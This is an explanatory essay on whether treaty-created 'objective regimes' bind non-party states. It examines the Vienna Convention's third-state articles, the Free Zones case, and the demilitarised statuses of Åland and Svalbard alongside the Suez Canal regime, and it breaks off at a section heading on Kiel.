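# Objective regimes: can a treaty bind states that never joined it?

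## What is an objective regime, and which rule does it depart from?

In international law, an objective regime is a legal status that a treaty gives to something, nearly always a place, and that some lawyers think applies to every state, including those that never joined the treaty. Lawyers have used the idea to explain why certain islands have no garrisons, why ships of all countries may use certain canals, and what states outside the Antarctic Treaty may do in Antarctica. The idea is controversial because it conflicts with a very old rule that a treaty operates only between the states that made it.

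Suppose two neighbours, A and B, agree by treaty that nobody shall station troops on an island that belongs to A. A third state, C, never signed the treaty and wants to land troops there. If C invades, the treaty hardly matters, because A's sovereignty and the general ban on force already forbid the landing. But if A changes its mind and invites C in, A breaks its word to B, and the question is whether C wrongs B too. A believer in objective regimes says it does, because the island's demilitarised status (no forces or fortifications in peacetime) holds against everybody. The ordinary law of treaties supports the opposite answer, because C promised B nothing.

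The vocabulary of treaty law comes from the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). The Commission is a United Nations body of jurists, and its draft became the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main code of rules on treaties, which has been in force since 1980 and has 119 parties. A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. A party is a state that has agreed to be bound by a treaty that is now in force for it. Every other state is a third state, or outsider, even if it took part in the whole negotiation, or signed but never ratified a treaty that required ratification.

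The rule that protects C is the consent rule, known in Latin as *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt* (agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties). It began in Roman contract law, but the International Law Commission based it on the sovereignty and independence of states, not on the similarity between treaties and contracts. Schweisfurth (1985) explains the reasoning in *International Treaties and Third States*: international society has no legislature above its members, so if some states could make rules for another by agreeing among themselves, they would have legal authority over it, and the states would no longer be equals.

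On this reasoning, a treaty's importance does not make it binding on states outside it. Some Soviet writers argued that the Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bound even states that had not joined them, because world peace depended on general observance. Schweisfurth accepted that this was a good reason to want those states to comply, but denied that it gave them a legal duty to do so.

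Judges and arbitrators have applied this rule firmly. In the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928, Judge Huber held that treaties in which other states recognised Spain's sovereignty over the Philippines could not bind the Netherlands. In the River Oder case, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, refused to treat the 1921 Barcelona Convention on navigable waterways as binding on Poland, which was not a party. That case is especially relevant because freedom of navigation is one of the standard candidates for an objective regime. The rule also stops outsiders from claiming a treaty's benefits. In the Clipperton Island arbitration, Mexico could not hold France to the Act of Berlin's duty to give notice of new occupations of territory, partly because Mexico had not signed the Act.

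### Articles 34 to 38

Five articles of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* deal with third states, meaning states that are not party to a given treaty. Under Article 34, the consent rule, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. The Convention is also a treaty, so it strictly governs only its own parties, but the International Law Commission found "almost universal agreement" on the principle before it drafted the article.

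Duties come under Article 35, which has two conditions. The parties must intend the provision to create a duty for the outsider, and the outsider must accept that duty expressly and in writing. The Commission had asked only for express acceptance. At the Vienna conference, the delegation of the Republic of Viet-Nam proposed adding "in writing", arguing that oral statements could be misunderstood and that developing countries in particular needed the safeguard. Rozakis, in *Treaties and Third States* (1975), gives the vote on this change as 44 to 19, with 31 abstentions. The amended article then passed by 99 to none. Under Article 35, C would not be bound even if it stayed silent about the island for fifty years.

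The Commission reasoned that when an outside state accepts a duty under a treaty, it in effect makes a second agreement with the parties, and the duty is based on that agreement. The Commission allowed for one special case, in which an aggressor state incurs duties through measures that conform to the United Nations Charter.

Rights are easier to acquire. Under Article 36 the parties must again intend to create the right, and they may grant it to one state, a group of states or all states. The outsider must assent, but the law presumes assent unless there is some sign to the contrary or the treaty provides otherwise. This leniency makes sense because a state is free to waive a right it doesn't want. A mere benefit, however, is not a right. If the treaty between A and B happens to keep the waters around the island calm, C's merchant ships are better off, but C has no legal claim to the calm.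 An outsider that exercises a right must respect the conditions attached to it. These may include reasonable rules made by the state whose river or canal it is using, so long as those rules conform to the treaty.

The Commission's members disagreed about when an outsider acquires a right under a treaty. Some held that the treaty only offers the right, which the outsider must then accept. Others, including all four of the Commission's successive special rapporteurs on treaties, held that the right exists at once and lasts until the outsider disclaims it. The Commission's commentary, in the United Nations record of the Vienna conference, describes the disagreement as mostly doctrinal. It gives one example where the answer might matter, a dispute between the United States Treasury and State Department over whether the Finnish peace treaty had given the United States an actual right. The presumption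 of assent further reduced the difference between the two views, and the wording of Article 36 is compatible with both.

Under Article 37, once an outsider has accepted a duty, changing or ending it requires the consent of both the parties and the outsider, unless they agreed otherwise. The parties may revoke an outsider's right, however, unless it can be shown that they meant it to be irrevocable without the outsider's consent. A 1964 draft had protected rights and duties alike. Some governments objected that this gave outsiders a veto over treaties they had not joined, and the Commission saw a danger that states would stop granting rights such as navigation. Schweisfurth writes as though an outsider's right were always safe from revocation, which goes further than Article 37 does.

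Most of the later argument relies on the remaining article, Article 38. It provides that nothing in the other articles prevents a treaty rule from becoming binding on outsiders as customary international law, meaning a rule that states generally follow in practice and regard as law. The Commission's examples were the Hague Conventions on land warfare, the agreements that neutralised Switzerland, and various treaties on international waterways. It added that in such cases the duty comes from custom, and that the treaty itself has no legal effect on outsiders.

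How much that distinction protects C depends on which states must recognise a customary rule before it binds C. Schweisfurth reads the International Court's 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment as holding that recognition by a great many states, including those specially interested, is enough. He and Rozakis prefer the stricter view that C itself must have recognised the rule. Otherwise, Schweisfurth argues, lawyers would be evading Article 34 by attributing the same duty to custom instead of the treaty.

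### The Free Zones case

The standard application of the consent rule is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex* (1932), a dispute between France and Switzerland over strips of land near Geneva. The settlement after Napoleon's defeat required France to draw its customs line west of the Jura mountains, so the district of Gex remained French but lay outside the line. In the 1816 Treaty of Turin, the King of Sardinia, who then held Savoy, made Switzerland a similar promise about a belt of Savoy, and in 1829 he also gave up a customs office at Saint-Gingolph. France held all the zones after it annexed Savoy in 1860.

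The parties to the Treaty of Versailles later declared, in Article 435, paragraph 2, that the old provisions on the zones were "no longer consistent with present conditions", and that France and Switzerland were to settle the status of the zones between themselves. France argued that this had abolished the zones. Switzerland was not a party to the treaty, but it had agreed to the article in a note of 5 May 1919, with the explicit reservation that its acceptance should not be taken as agreement to suppress the zones. The parties to the treaty placed an extract from that note immediately after the article, as an annex.

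The Court rejected the French argument on two grounds. The first was the text. In the first paragraph of the same article, which concerned a neutralised zone in Savoy, the parties had used the same phrase about present conditions and had then expressly abrogated the old provisions, after France and Switzerland had agreed to this. In the second paragraph they abrogated nothing and merely left the two countries to negotiate. The Court then added that, even if the article had meant what France said, it was not binding on Switzerland "except to the extent to which that country accepted it", and the Swiss note fixed that extent. Lawyers remember the case for this second ground. Although it was a fallback, it is still strong authority, because the Court called the point certain and was speaking of one of the largest peace treaties ever made.

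The judgment also contains a passage that the Commission's two camps later argued over. The Court said that one should not lightly presume that states meant to give an outsider an actual right, but that nothing prevents them from doing so, and that the answer depends on what they intended in each case. Three judges dissented from the idea that a treaty could do this by itself. The camp that believed in immediate rights relied on the passage, while their opponents denied that it settled the question. Its closing words lend the opponents some support, since they refer to a right that the outsider "has accepted as such".

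### A working definition

An objective regime is a status created by treaty, usually for a place, that is said to hold for all states and not only for the parties. Lawyers call such a status valid *erga omnes*, "towards all". The definition doesn't explain why the status holds for all states, and most of the dispute is about that question. Members of the Commission who disliked the concept still accepted that some treaty rights and duties hold for everyone, but they attributed this to Article 36 or to custom and saw no need for treaties to have a special power to bind all states. The members who did see a need included Humphrey Waldock, the Commission's last special rapporteur on treaties, who proposed an article on objective regimes in 1964.

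The list of candidates for objective regimes varies little from writer to writer. It begins with treaties that demilitarise a territory or neutralise it, which means barring its use for war, followed by treaties that open international rivers, straits or canals to shipping. Commission members who accepted the idea added the Antarctic Treaty as a recent example. Some lists also include treaties that found international organisations, on the theory that even non-members must treat the United Nations as a legal person. Schweisfurth quoted with approval the jurist Philippe Cahier's remark that the notion was mostly a creation of scholars and had appeared in practice only twice, over the Åland islands and Namibia.

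Two related ideas are described in some of the same language. Every state has an interest in the performance of a duty owed to all states, such as the duty not to commit genocide, but whether a treaty can impose a duty on a state that never accepted it is a separate question. A peremptory norm, under Article 53 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, is a rule so fundamental that any treaty that conflicts with it is void. Nobody claims that a ban on garrisons on one island has that rank.

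### Rights, duties and later owners

The phrase "objective regime" blurs together three claims that need different evidence. One is that a treaty can give rights to outsiders. If A and B promise that ships of every nation may shelter in the island's harbour, C may well be able to insist on it, but Article 36 already explains that result within the consent rule, because C's assent is presumed. Foreign ships' use of a canal is therefore weak evidence that treaties can bind outsiders.

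Objective regimes depart from the ordinary rule mainly because they are said to impose duties on states outside the treaty. The Commission agreed unanimously that "a treaty never by its own force alone creates obligations for non-parties". Yet the United Nations commentary that records this agreement also defines objective regimes as "obligations and rights valid *erga omnes*" and notes that some members believed treaties could create them. It does not explain how those members reconciled the two positions. They may have thought of the duties as conditions attached to rights, or the Commission may have been less united than it appears.

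The remaining claim concerns a later owner. Suppose A sells the island to D, which never signed the treaty with B. May D build barracks? Unlike C, D took its title from a state that had already given up the right to fortify the island. In the Free Zones judgment, for example, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that France had to respect the Saint-Gingolph arrangement, which Sardinia had made, because France had succeeded Sardinia as sovereign over the territory.

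Supporters of objective regimes can fairly cite that holding against whoever holds the land, but not against a state that has never held it. Even for later owners, the example is imperfect support, because France had itself agreed in the 1860 treaty of annexation that Sardinia could transfer the neutralised parts of Savoy only on the conditions on which Sardinia held them. The International Law Commission left the succession of states out of its draft on treaties, so Articles 34 to 38 do not settle D's position.

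A treaty can also have a weaker effect that is easily mistaken for a duty. It may be opposable to an outsider, meaning that the outsider must accept the resulting situation as lawful but is not bound by the treaty. In Schweisfurth's words, outsiders must respect other states' lawful treaties "as a legal fact". The Soviet Union thought the North Atlantic Treaty bad for its security and in 1951 tried to talk Turkey out of joining, but it had no legal means of opposing the treaty and owed no duties under it. Some treaties alter an outsider's position more directly. When one state cedes territory to another, all other states must deal with the new sovereign there. Schweisfurth traces that duty to general international law, with the treaty only triggering it.

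Rozakis describes something looser still. As neighbours, states often have to respect arrangements that others have lawfully made, for partly political reasons, even where a departure would breach no legal obligation. Outsiders' behaviour is therefore ambiguous evidence that they are legally bound. If C stays away from the island for a century, it may have felt bound, accepted that A was entitled to keep the place empty, or never wanted to go. Whether the status is binding or merely opposable matters only when A invites C in. B can complain to A in either case, but C has wronged B only if the status is binding.

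## Do the demilitarised islands of Åland and Svalbard bind states that never signed?

The closest real counterpart to A's island is Åland, a Swedish-speaking archipelago in the Baltic that belongs to Finland. Treaties going back to 1856 ban fortifications there. In 1920 three jurists advised the League of Nations that Sweden could insist on the 1856 ban although it had never signed the treaty, and that the ban also bound Finland, which did not exist as a state in 1856. Supporters of the idea of objective regimes have cited that advice ever since.

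### The 1856 convention and Sweden's claim

Sweden lost Åland to Russia in 1809, together with Finland. Its negotiators had asked Russia to promise not to fortify the islands, but failed to get that promise. Russia later began building a large fortress at Bomarsund, which a British and French force destroyed in 1854, during the Crimean War. When the war ended, on 30 March 1856, Britain and France made Russia promise in a separate convention that the islands "shall not be fortified" and that there would be no military or naval base on them.

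Only those three states were parties to the convention. The peace congress then annexed it to the general Treaty of Paris, whose parties also included Austria, Prussia, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire. Article 33 of that treaty gave the convention the same force as if it were part of the treaty. Sweden signed neither document. The ban covered fortifications and bases but did not prohibit fighting on the islands, so it demilitarised them without neutralising them.

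Finland declared its independence from Russia in December 1917 and claimed the Åland islands. The islanders wanted to rejoin Sweden, and Sweden demanded a plebiscite. In July 1920 the Council of the League of Nations asked a committee of jurists whether the dispute was an internal Finnish matter, which the Council could not take up, and which obligations to keep Åland demilitarised were still in force. The members were F. Larnaude, dean of the Paris law faculty, A. Struycken, a Dutch councillor of state, and Max Huber, a Swiss government legal adviser who decided the Island of Palmas arbitration eight years later.

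The League of Nations' *Report of the International Committee of Jurists* (1920) concluded that the dispute was not purely internal, because it arose while Finland was still becoming a state. That allowed the Council to act, and in June 1921 it recognised Finnish sovereignty in return for guarantees of the islanders' language and self-government. The jurists' answer on demilitarisation matters much more for objective regimes.

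### How the jurists reasoned

Russia had fortified the islands during the First World War, and its allies had let it, so the jurists had to decide whether the 1856 convention was still in force. They held that it was. The war had not cancelled it, because its three parties had fought on the same side. The fortifications had not ended it either, since Russia had assured Sweden, Britain and France that they were only for the duration of the war. In any case, the jurists found it hard to accept that one party's breach could end a treaty merely because the others had tolerated it.

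Sweden argued that the convention had created a servitude. In private law, a servitude is a burden on one piece of land for the benefit of another, such as a right of way, and it stays with the land when the owner sells. If Åland carried such a burden, Finland would have acquired the islands subject to it. The League of Nations jurists rejected this theory because states did not generally accept that servitudes existed in international law, and an arbitral tribunal had disputed the idea in the 1910 North Atlantic fisheries case. A servitude also needs land that benefits from it, and Sweden's territory could hardly qualify because neither the convention nor the peace treaty mentioned Sweden.

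For much the same reason, the jurists found that ordinary treaty law gave Sweden no claim. Sweden had no contractual right because it had not signed. It also had no right as a third party, because the convention did not name it as a holder of rights or even as an intended beneficiary. Sweden would probably fail under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention today, which also requires that the parties intended to create the right.

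The jurists relied on the purpose of the settlement. They admitted that the convention's wording alone suggested a promise to Britain and France, which could release Russia from it at any time. But the preliminary peace terms had allowed the belligerents to add conditions in the interest of Europe, and the allies first added the ban on military works in Åland. The convention's preamble referred to extending the restored peace to the Baltic. Against Russia's wishes, Article 33 then brought in powers that had taken no part in the Baltic fighting.

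The jurists concluded from this that the powers had meant to make the ban part of "European law". They added that since 1815 the powers had often tried to create "true objective law, a real political status", with effects beyond the contracting parties.

Therefore, neither a single power nor a few of the signatories acting among themselves could abolish the arrangement. Sweden, as a state directly interested, could insist on compliance. Finland had to observe the ban because a new state that asks for recognition must accept the international settlements that already govern its territory. The jurists applied the same rule to Sweden, which could not fortify the islands either if it ever won them. Finland would then be entitled to object as the neighbour. They thought the ban existed to stop any holder of such a strategic place from gaining too much influence, and that this reason would apply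 whoever owned the islands. Russia, which had been bound by the islands' status when it held them, could now invoke that status too.

### What the jurists' opinion supports

Sweden's right departs from the consent rule now stated in Articles 34 and 36, since the jurists upheld Sweden's claim despite finding no intention to benefit it. But they limited the right severely. Sweden could insist on the ban only until the parties cancelled it, which they could do together without asking Sweden, much as Article 37 now lets parties revoke most outsiders' rights. The jurists also noted that Sweden had always claimed the right and that no signatory had ever disputed it. A sceptic can reply that the right came from this long practice, and that "objective law" was only a name for the result.

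Finland is in the position of D, the later owner of the island. Its duty came with the territory, and lawyers would now usually treat it as a question of succession to territorial treaties. Finland had also partly consented. In December 1918 it agreed with Sweden and Germany that the Russian fortifications would be demolished, which the jurists cited as proof that the international interest had lasted. Agreeing to the demolition of particular works is less than accepting the whole 1856 ban, but it makes Finland an imperfect example of a state bound entirely against its will.

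The jurists' opinion barely addresses distant states that never signed. It gives a right to "every State interested" but imposes a duty only on a state in possession of the islands. The 1856 terms also contained very little for an outsider to obey. If Russia had leased a harbour in Åland to the United States for a naval base, the jurists would certainly have condemned Russia. Nobody asked them whether the United States would have wronged Sweden, and their appeal to "European law" makes it harder to answer yes for a state outside Europe. The jurists did not develop the suggestion that great powers can act as a legislature for their region, though some later writers have taken it up.

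The opinion was also only advisory, and three lawyers completed it in about five weeks. Sweden relied on it briefly before seeking, with the League's help, a new convention that it could sign itself.

### The treaties of 1921, 1940 and 1947

Ten states concluded that convention in Geneva on 20 October 1921: Finland, Sweden, Britain, France, Germany, Denmark, Italy, Poland, Estonia and Latvia. It renewed the demilitarisation and neutralised the islands for the first time, which meant they had to stay outside any theatre of war. Finland may keep ordinary police there and send in armed forces temporarily if exceptional circumstances threaten public order. If war breaks out in the Baltic, Finland may lay mines in the surrounding waters (Article 6), and it may repel a sudden attack until the other parties can intervene (Article 7). The convention stays in force whatever changes occur in the Baltic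 (Article 8), and it has no withdrawal clause.

In Article 9, which bears most directly on outsiders, the parties asked the League's Council to bring the convention to the notice of all League members, so that they would respect the islands' status as a recognised rule of conduct. Hannikainen (1994), in *The Continued Validity of the Demilitarised and Neutralised Status*, takes this as a sign that the parties intended the convention to matter across the whole League. The request can also be read as a sign that other states were not already bound, because the parties had no need to ask for respect they were already owed. Hannikainen finds it surprising that the same article lets another state join only if all the parties agree to invite it, which they have never done.

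Soviet Russia was the most important absentee and never became a party to the 1921 convention. In radio messages of October 1919 and July 1920, its government had declared that no decision on Åland could have value without Russia's participation. The jurists had replied that Russia's abnormal situation should not hold up the others, and that it could join a settlement once it had a recognised government.

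In 1939, with war approaching, Finland and Sweden proposed to loosen the regime on Åland. Their Stockholm Plan would have removed the southernmost islands from the demilitarised zone and let Finland prepare defences in the rest for ten years, with Swedish troops if Finland asked for them. The other parties to the convention agreed, Britain and France with some conditions, but the Soviet Union, which was not a party, vetoed the plan in the League's Council, and Sweden then withdrew its bill from parliament. The Soviet Union thus preserved a regime that it had refused in advance to recognise. But it did so through its seat on the Council, which supervised the convention, so the episode is poor evidence that an interested outsider has a legal right of its own.

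After defeating Finland in the Winter War, the Soviet Union obtained a treaty of its own, signed in Moscow on 11 October 1940. Finland promised not to fortify Åland or make it available to foreign armed forces. The Soviet Union also gained a consulate in Mariehamn, the islands' capital, with the right to monitor compliance. On the 1920 jurists' reasoning, it could already have insisted on demilitarisation as an interested power. It evidently preferred an explicit promise, though the right to monitor was reason enough to want a treaty. The 1947 Paris Peace Treaty, whose parties included Britain and the Soviet Union, required the islands to remain demilitarised, and Finland and Russia confirmed the 1940 treaty in 1992.

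Finland had fortified the islands twice during the war, in 1939 and 1941. Several scholars whom Hannikainen cites think that the 1939 works went beyond what the 1921 convention allowed. Finland notified the other parties each time and received no complaint, and in 1939 it took their silence as assent. This counts against the view that the status does not depend on its parties' wishes, since the parties appear to have let it lapse when it became inconvenient and then restored it by treaty.

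These treaties leave one gap where the doctrine would matter in practice. Russia has promised to respect Åland's demilitarisation but has never accepted the neutralisation of 1921. A Russian operation in Åland during a war would therefore violate the 1921 status only if that status binds all states, not just the parties. The general ban on aggression would apply either way.

Hannikainen reports a range of opinion on Åland. Marja Lehto, a Finnish international lawyer, thought in 1991 that the demilitarisation was "most likely to have achieved the status of an objective regime". Lehto also argued that the Soviet Union had accepted the neutralisation through its own conduct. Rotkirch considered the islands' status part of customary international law and binding on all states. Hannikainen thought a permanent settlement, his other name for an objective regime, could be argued for, but not without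 doubt. He thought one could safely claim only a regional custom of the Baltic, or perhaps of Europe.

Each of these views has a weakness. If Russia accepted the neutralisation by its conduct, it is bound by that acceptance rather than by any special power of the treaty. Custom is also a source of law separate from the treaty, and a regional custom does not obviously bind Japan or Brazil. The supporting practice consists mostly of states leaving the islands alone, and most of them had no reason to do otherwise. In the Second World War both Germany and the Soviet Union had plans to occupy Åland, and Hannikainen does not suggest that respect for its legal status stopped them.

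Many distant states may have a duty to respect Åland's demilitarisation in wartime because they joined a different treaty. Article 60 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to respect demilitarised zones during international armed conflicts. By June 1994, 133 states, including Russia, had ratified the Protocol. Their respect for Åland in wartime would therefore not show that the Åland treaties bind outsiders.

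### Åland inside NATO

Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden followed in March 2024. Finland told the alliance that it would continue to respect all the Åland agreements. According to Jansson's *The Åland autonomy and demilitarization in a changing security environment*, none of the 30 existing members objected. Only eight of them were parties to the 1921 convention. Because Finland was describing its own obligations, the other 22, by not objecting, accepted only that Finland could keep its promises, which makes the arrangement at most opposable to them.

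The United States is not a party to any of the four Åland treaties, so it is in the same position as C. If Finland offered it an air base on the islands, Finland would break its commitments to Sweden, Russia and others. Whether the United States would also wrong them by accepting is unsettled, because Finland has made no such offer. The Northern Voices' *170 Years Without a Garrison* (2026) notes that the defence agreement between the two countries, in force since September 2024, lists fifteen places in Finland for military cooperation, none of them in Åland. Finland's own obligations are enough to explain why Åland is not on the list.

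The official Finnish position, as Kuusela describes it in *Northern European security and defence in the new era*, is that NATO membership leaves Åland's status unchanged. Finland is responsible for defending the islands' neutrality, and the treaties do not conflict with Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the alliance's mutual defence clause. The government reviewed the law again in 2023, after a campaign to close the Russian consulate. The abstract of the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Report on the special status of Åland under international law* (2023) bases the status on treaties in force and long, consistent practice, and adds that it is also considered regional European customary law. This is close to Hannikainen's cautious conclusion of 1994, and more modest than claiming that the status is valid for every state.

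The Northern Voices reports that the ministry found treaty law offered no certain and indisputable way to end or suspend the clause on the consulate. Finland's leaders decided on the basis of the analysis to take no action, according to the Finnish Government's *President and Ministerial Committee on Foreign and Security Policy discuss situation* (2023).

### The Finnish debate in 2026

The case for ending the regime is mainly military. Critics say an attacker could occupy the islands before Finland could respond, and whoever holds them can threaten shipping to Finland's west coast and to Stockholm. The Week's *The peaceful archipelago that may take up arms* quotes Pekka Toveri, a member of the European Parliament and former Finnish major general, as saying that the status "only benefits Russia". As early as 1993, Major Mikko Taavitsainen proposed in Finland's military journal that Finland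 denounce the treaties as obsolete, just as it had denounced the arms limits of the 1947 peace treaty in 1990.

Another officer, Major Daniel Forsell, made the most detailed recent proposal in a thesis for the Finnish National Defence University in late 2025. According to a summary in The Northern Voices, Finland would first end the 1856 and 1921 conventions by agreement among their signatories, then end the 1940 treaty by notifying Russia and accepting the political consequences. Forsell relies on changed circumstances, obsolescence and national security.

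The first step of this plan, an agreement among all the signatories of the 1856 convention, would need Russia's consent. Russia is one of the three signatories, and the 1920 jurists held that it remained a party after losing the islands. Article 5 of the 1947 peace treaty would also have to be repealed. Neither obstacle depends on the doctrine of objective regimes. Even on the jurists' theory, the parties could end the ban if all of them agreed.

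Peifer (2026) argues for keeping the regime in *Why Norway and Finland Should Preserve Two of Europe's Most Important Demilitarized Zones*. Finland can already defend the area from elsewhere, so new bases would add little, while abandoning the treaties would give Russia a propaganda victory and damage Finland's reputation for keeping agreements. Peifer thinks small states depend on that reputation more than large ones do. The argument is about prudence and good faith towards the parties, so it would hold even if the treaties had no effect on outsiders.

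Opinion on Åland's demilitarisation differs between the islands and mainland Finland. In a March 2026 survey, 73% of Ålanders wanted to keep it. Polls on the mainland have found majorities open to ending it, although the most often quoted figures, according to The Northern Voices, date from 2022. A June letter in the local newspaper Ålandstidningen, *SDP står starkt bakom demilitariseringen* (2026), said the Social Democrats firmly supported keeping the demilitarisation. President Alexander Stubb said in March that he was "completely confident" that Finland's forces could defend the islands in a crisis.

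Finland's government has sought more control over the islands without reopening the treaties. In November 2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026), it proposed urgent changes to the autonomy law so that the state could take over property there for security reasons. The changes would affect who owns land in Åland but not the ban on fortifications.

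### Svalbard and the Soviet protest

Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago then called Spitsbergen, belonged to no state before the First World War. The treaty signed in Paris on 9 February 1920 gave it to Norway. Peifer lists the nine signatories as Norway, Denmark, Sweden, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. In exchange for sovereignty, Norway gave the other parties' nationals broad economic rights and accepted military limits. Under Article 9, it may not build fortifications there or create or allow a naval base, and the islands "may never be used for warlike purposes".

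Norway's duties raise none of the difficulties that Finland's do, because Norway signed the treaty that imposed them and has held the islands ever since. Only the closing words of Article 9 could plausibly bind states that never signed. They describe the islands without naming any state, as one would expect in a treaty meant to create an objective regime. But a treaty can use impersonal language and still bind only its parties, and lawyers applying the consent rule would normally read it that way.

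Russia had old interests in Svalbard, but the powers left it out of the treaty negotiations because they did not recognise the Soviet government. The Soviet government protested in 1920 that the treaty did not bind it. In 1924, the year Norway recognised the Soviet government, it recognised Norway's sovereignty over the islands and dropped its objection. It became a party to the treaty in 1935.

The drafters of the Svalbard Treaty had provided for Russia's absence. Article 10 gave Russian nationals the same rights as those of the parties until Russia could join, and it put no duties on Russia in the meantime. Articles 35 and 36 of the Vienna Convention set out the same pattern nearly fifty years later.

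The Soviet protest is better evidence about the doctrine than the Soviet accession. A state that joins a treaty consents to its duties, and the Soviet Union had good reason to join whatever it thought of objective regimes, since membership secured its economic rights. When it protested, it was an outsider with a strong interest in Svalbard, and its acceptance would have been evidence for the doctrine. Supporters can answer that in the protest the Soviet Union objected to its exclusion from the talks and did not claim a right to build bases on Svalbard. That weakens the protest as evidence about demilitarisation in particular. But because of the protest, no one can argue that the Soviet Union consented by silence before 1924, and Norway ended the dispute by obtaining Soviet recognition.

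## Who may use a canal opened by treaty, and who must respect its neutrality?

Outsiders have more to claim from a canal than from an island without a garrison, because they can use the canal as a shortcut. The treaties behind the Suez, Kiel and Panama canals open them to the ships of nearly every country. The Suez and Panama treaties are also meant to keep war away from the canals, which can only work if states that never signed also refrain from attacking. An outsider using a canal only has to follow the rules of passage, but respecting the canal's neutrality may require it to forgo attacking a target in wartime.

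### Suez: passage for every flag

Nine states signed the Suez convention in Constantinople on 29 October 1888: Britain, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Spain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Russia and the Ottoman Empire, to which Egypt then belonged. Article I, which the online archive CVCE reproduces in *Convention respecting the Free Navigation of the Suez Maritime Canal*, opens the canal to merchant ships and warships "without distinction of flag", in war as well as peace, and rules out any blockade. This gave everyone a right to use the canal, including the Ottoman Empire's enemies.

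It is harder to tell who must respect the canal's neutrality. In Article I the parties promise not to interfere with the canal, and in Article IV they agree that there shall be no act of hostility in it, even in a war that involves the Ottoman Empire. Articles V and VII use broader terms. "Belligerent Powers" may not land troops or munitions in the canal, and "the Powers" may not keep warships there. A supporter of objective regimes could read those phrases as covering non-parties such as Brazil or Japan. But in Article XVI the parties undertake to tell other states about the treaty and invite them to join, which would be odd if those states already had all its duties. The 1921 convention on Åland raises the same doubt, although its parties gave other states little opportunity to join.

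Most of the rules that a foreign captain would meet are conditions of passage. A warship from a country at war must go through without delay and may take on only the supplies it strictly needs. It may spend no more than 24 hours at Port Said or Suez unless it is in distress, and an enemy ship must wait 24 hours before following it out. A state outside the treaty that sends a ship through accepts these conditions along with the right of passage, as Article 36 of the Vienna Convention now provides, so its duty to obey them can be explained without a theory of objective regimes.

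Egypt's position resembles Finland's, because Egypt became sovereign over the canal after others had settled its status. On 26 July 1956 it nationalised the Suez Canal Company, which had run the waterway until then. The Egyptian Mission to the United Nations maintained that the company had always been Egyptian, so nationalising it did not affect Egypt's international commitments, including the 1888 Convention. Article XIV of the convention supports that argument, since under it the parties' engagements do not end when the company's concession does.

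Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt that autumn, and the canal stayed shut until the following spring. On 24 April 1957 Egypt announced that it was open again and issued a declaration on how it would run. *Security Council* (2009) summarises the declaration in ten points, the first of which reaffirms the "terms and the spirit" of the 1888 Convention. In a covering letter, now in the United Nations archives, Egypt wrote that it made the declaration to fulfil its obligations under the convention. It therefore treated the old duties as already its own. This supports the view that such duties pass to a later owner, though it can't show what would have happened if Egypt had refused them.

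Egypt's draft called respect for the convention its "unaltered policy and firm purpose". The edits in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Egypt* replaced this with a statement that Egypt "will respect" it. US officials evidently wanted a firmer commitment, since a government can change its policy whenever it likes.

Egypt also asked the United Nations to register the declaration under Article 102 of the Charter, which covers the registration of treaties and international agreements. This seems odd, since Egypt alone made the declaration. *Registration of the Egyptian Declaration on the Suez Canal*, a memorandum in the papers of Dag Hammarskjöld, then UN Secretary-General, defends the practice. It notes that the Secretariat had always registered certain declarations made by a single state, such as those in which new members accept the Charter.

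United Nations records show some dissatisfaction in the Security Council. One speaker observed that Egypt had produced a unilateral declaration when the Council had hoped for proposals to discuss. At a later meeting, a member argued that users of the canal could rely on the six principles the Council had approved in 1956, and that Egypt alone should not have the final say on what those principles meant.

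On 22 July 1957, in a declaration to the International Court of Justice, Egypt accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction over disputes under paragraph 9(b) of its Suez declaration, on condition of reciprocity. That paragraph concerned differences between the parties to the 1888 Convention. If Egypt turned back a ship from a state that was not a party, that state might have had a valid right of passage, but Egypt's acceptance gave it no way to bring the dispute before the Court.

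The 1957 declaration matters to the theory because it gave Egypt's duties a second legal basis. A state can bind itself by a public promise if it intends to be bound. After April 1957, a shipping nation outside the 1888 Constantinople Convention could hold Egypt to the declaration, whether or not the convention gave outsiders any rights. Egypt went on invoking the convention for decades. In a declaration printed by the United Nations Treaty Series (1987), it accepted a maritime convention only so far as that convention did not contradict the 1888 terms.

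### Israeli ships at Suez

Egypt had restricted traffic to and from Israel since the war of 1948. In September 1951 the Security Council adopted Resolution 95, which called on Egypt to lift the restrictions, mainly because neither side was still an active belligerent after two and a half years of armistice. Egypt did not comply. On 17 May 1957 Abdel Kader Hatem, spokesman for President Nasser, announced that no Israeli-flagged ship would pass. COJS's *May 17, 1957 Abdel Kader Hatem* (1957) records two grounds for the ban, the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and Article X of the 1888 Convention.

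The treaty's text gives the second ground little support. Article X frees Egypt's defence measures from the limits in Articles IV, V, VII and VIII, but not from Article I, which opens the canal to ships of every flag. Article XI also says that defence measures "shall not interfere with the free use of the Canal". The Charter argument was stronger, because a treaty of 1888 could hardly remove a right of self-defence that the Charter preserves. But Egypt still had to show that keeping out a merchant ship months after the fighting had stopped was defence against an armed attack.

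Israel had never joined the 1888 Convention but complained that Egypt was breaking it, a contention that Stavropoulos, the UN's Legal Counsel, set out in a memorandum to the Secretary-General. Neither of Hatem's grounds for refusing passage was that Israel had not joined the treaty. This is some evidence that outsiders had acquired a right of passage, since a government looking for reasons to refuse could easily have cited that one. Egypt and Israel settled the matter in their 1979 peace treaty, in which Egypt agreed that Israeli ships would have free passage on the basis of the 1888 Convention.

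This dispute concerned only Egypt's obligations to the canal's users, so nobody had to decide whether Israel, which was not a party to the treaty, had any obligations of its own regarding the canal.

### Kiel and the Wimbledon

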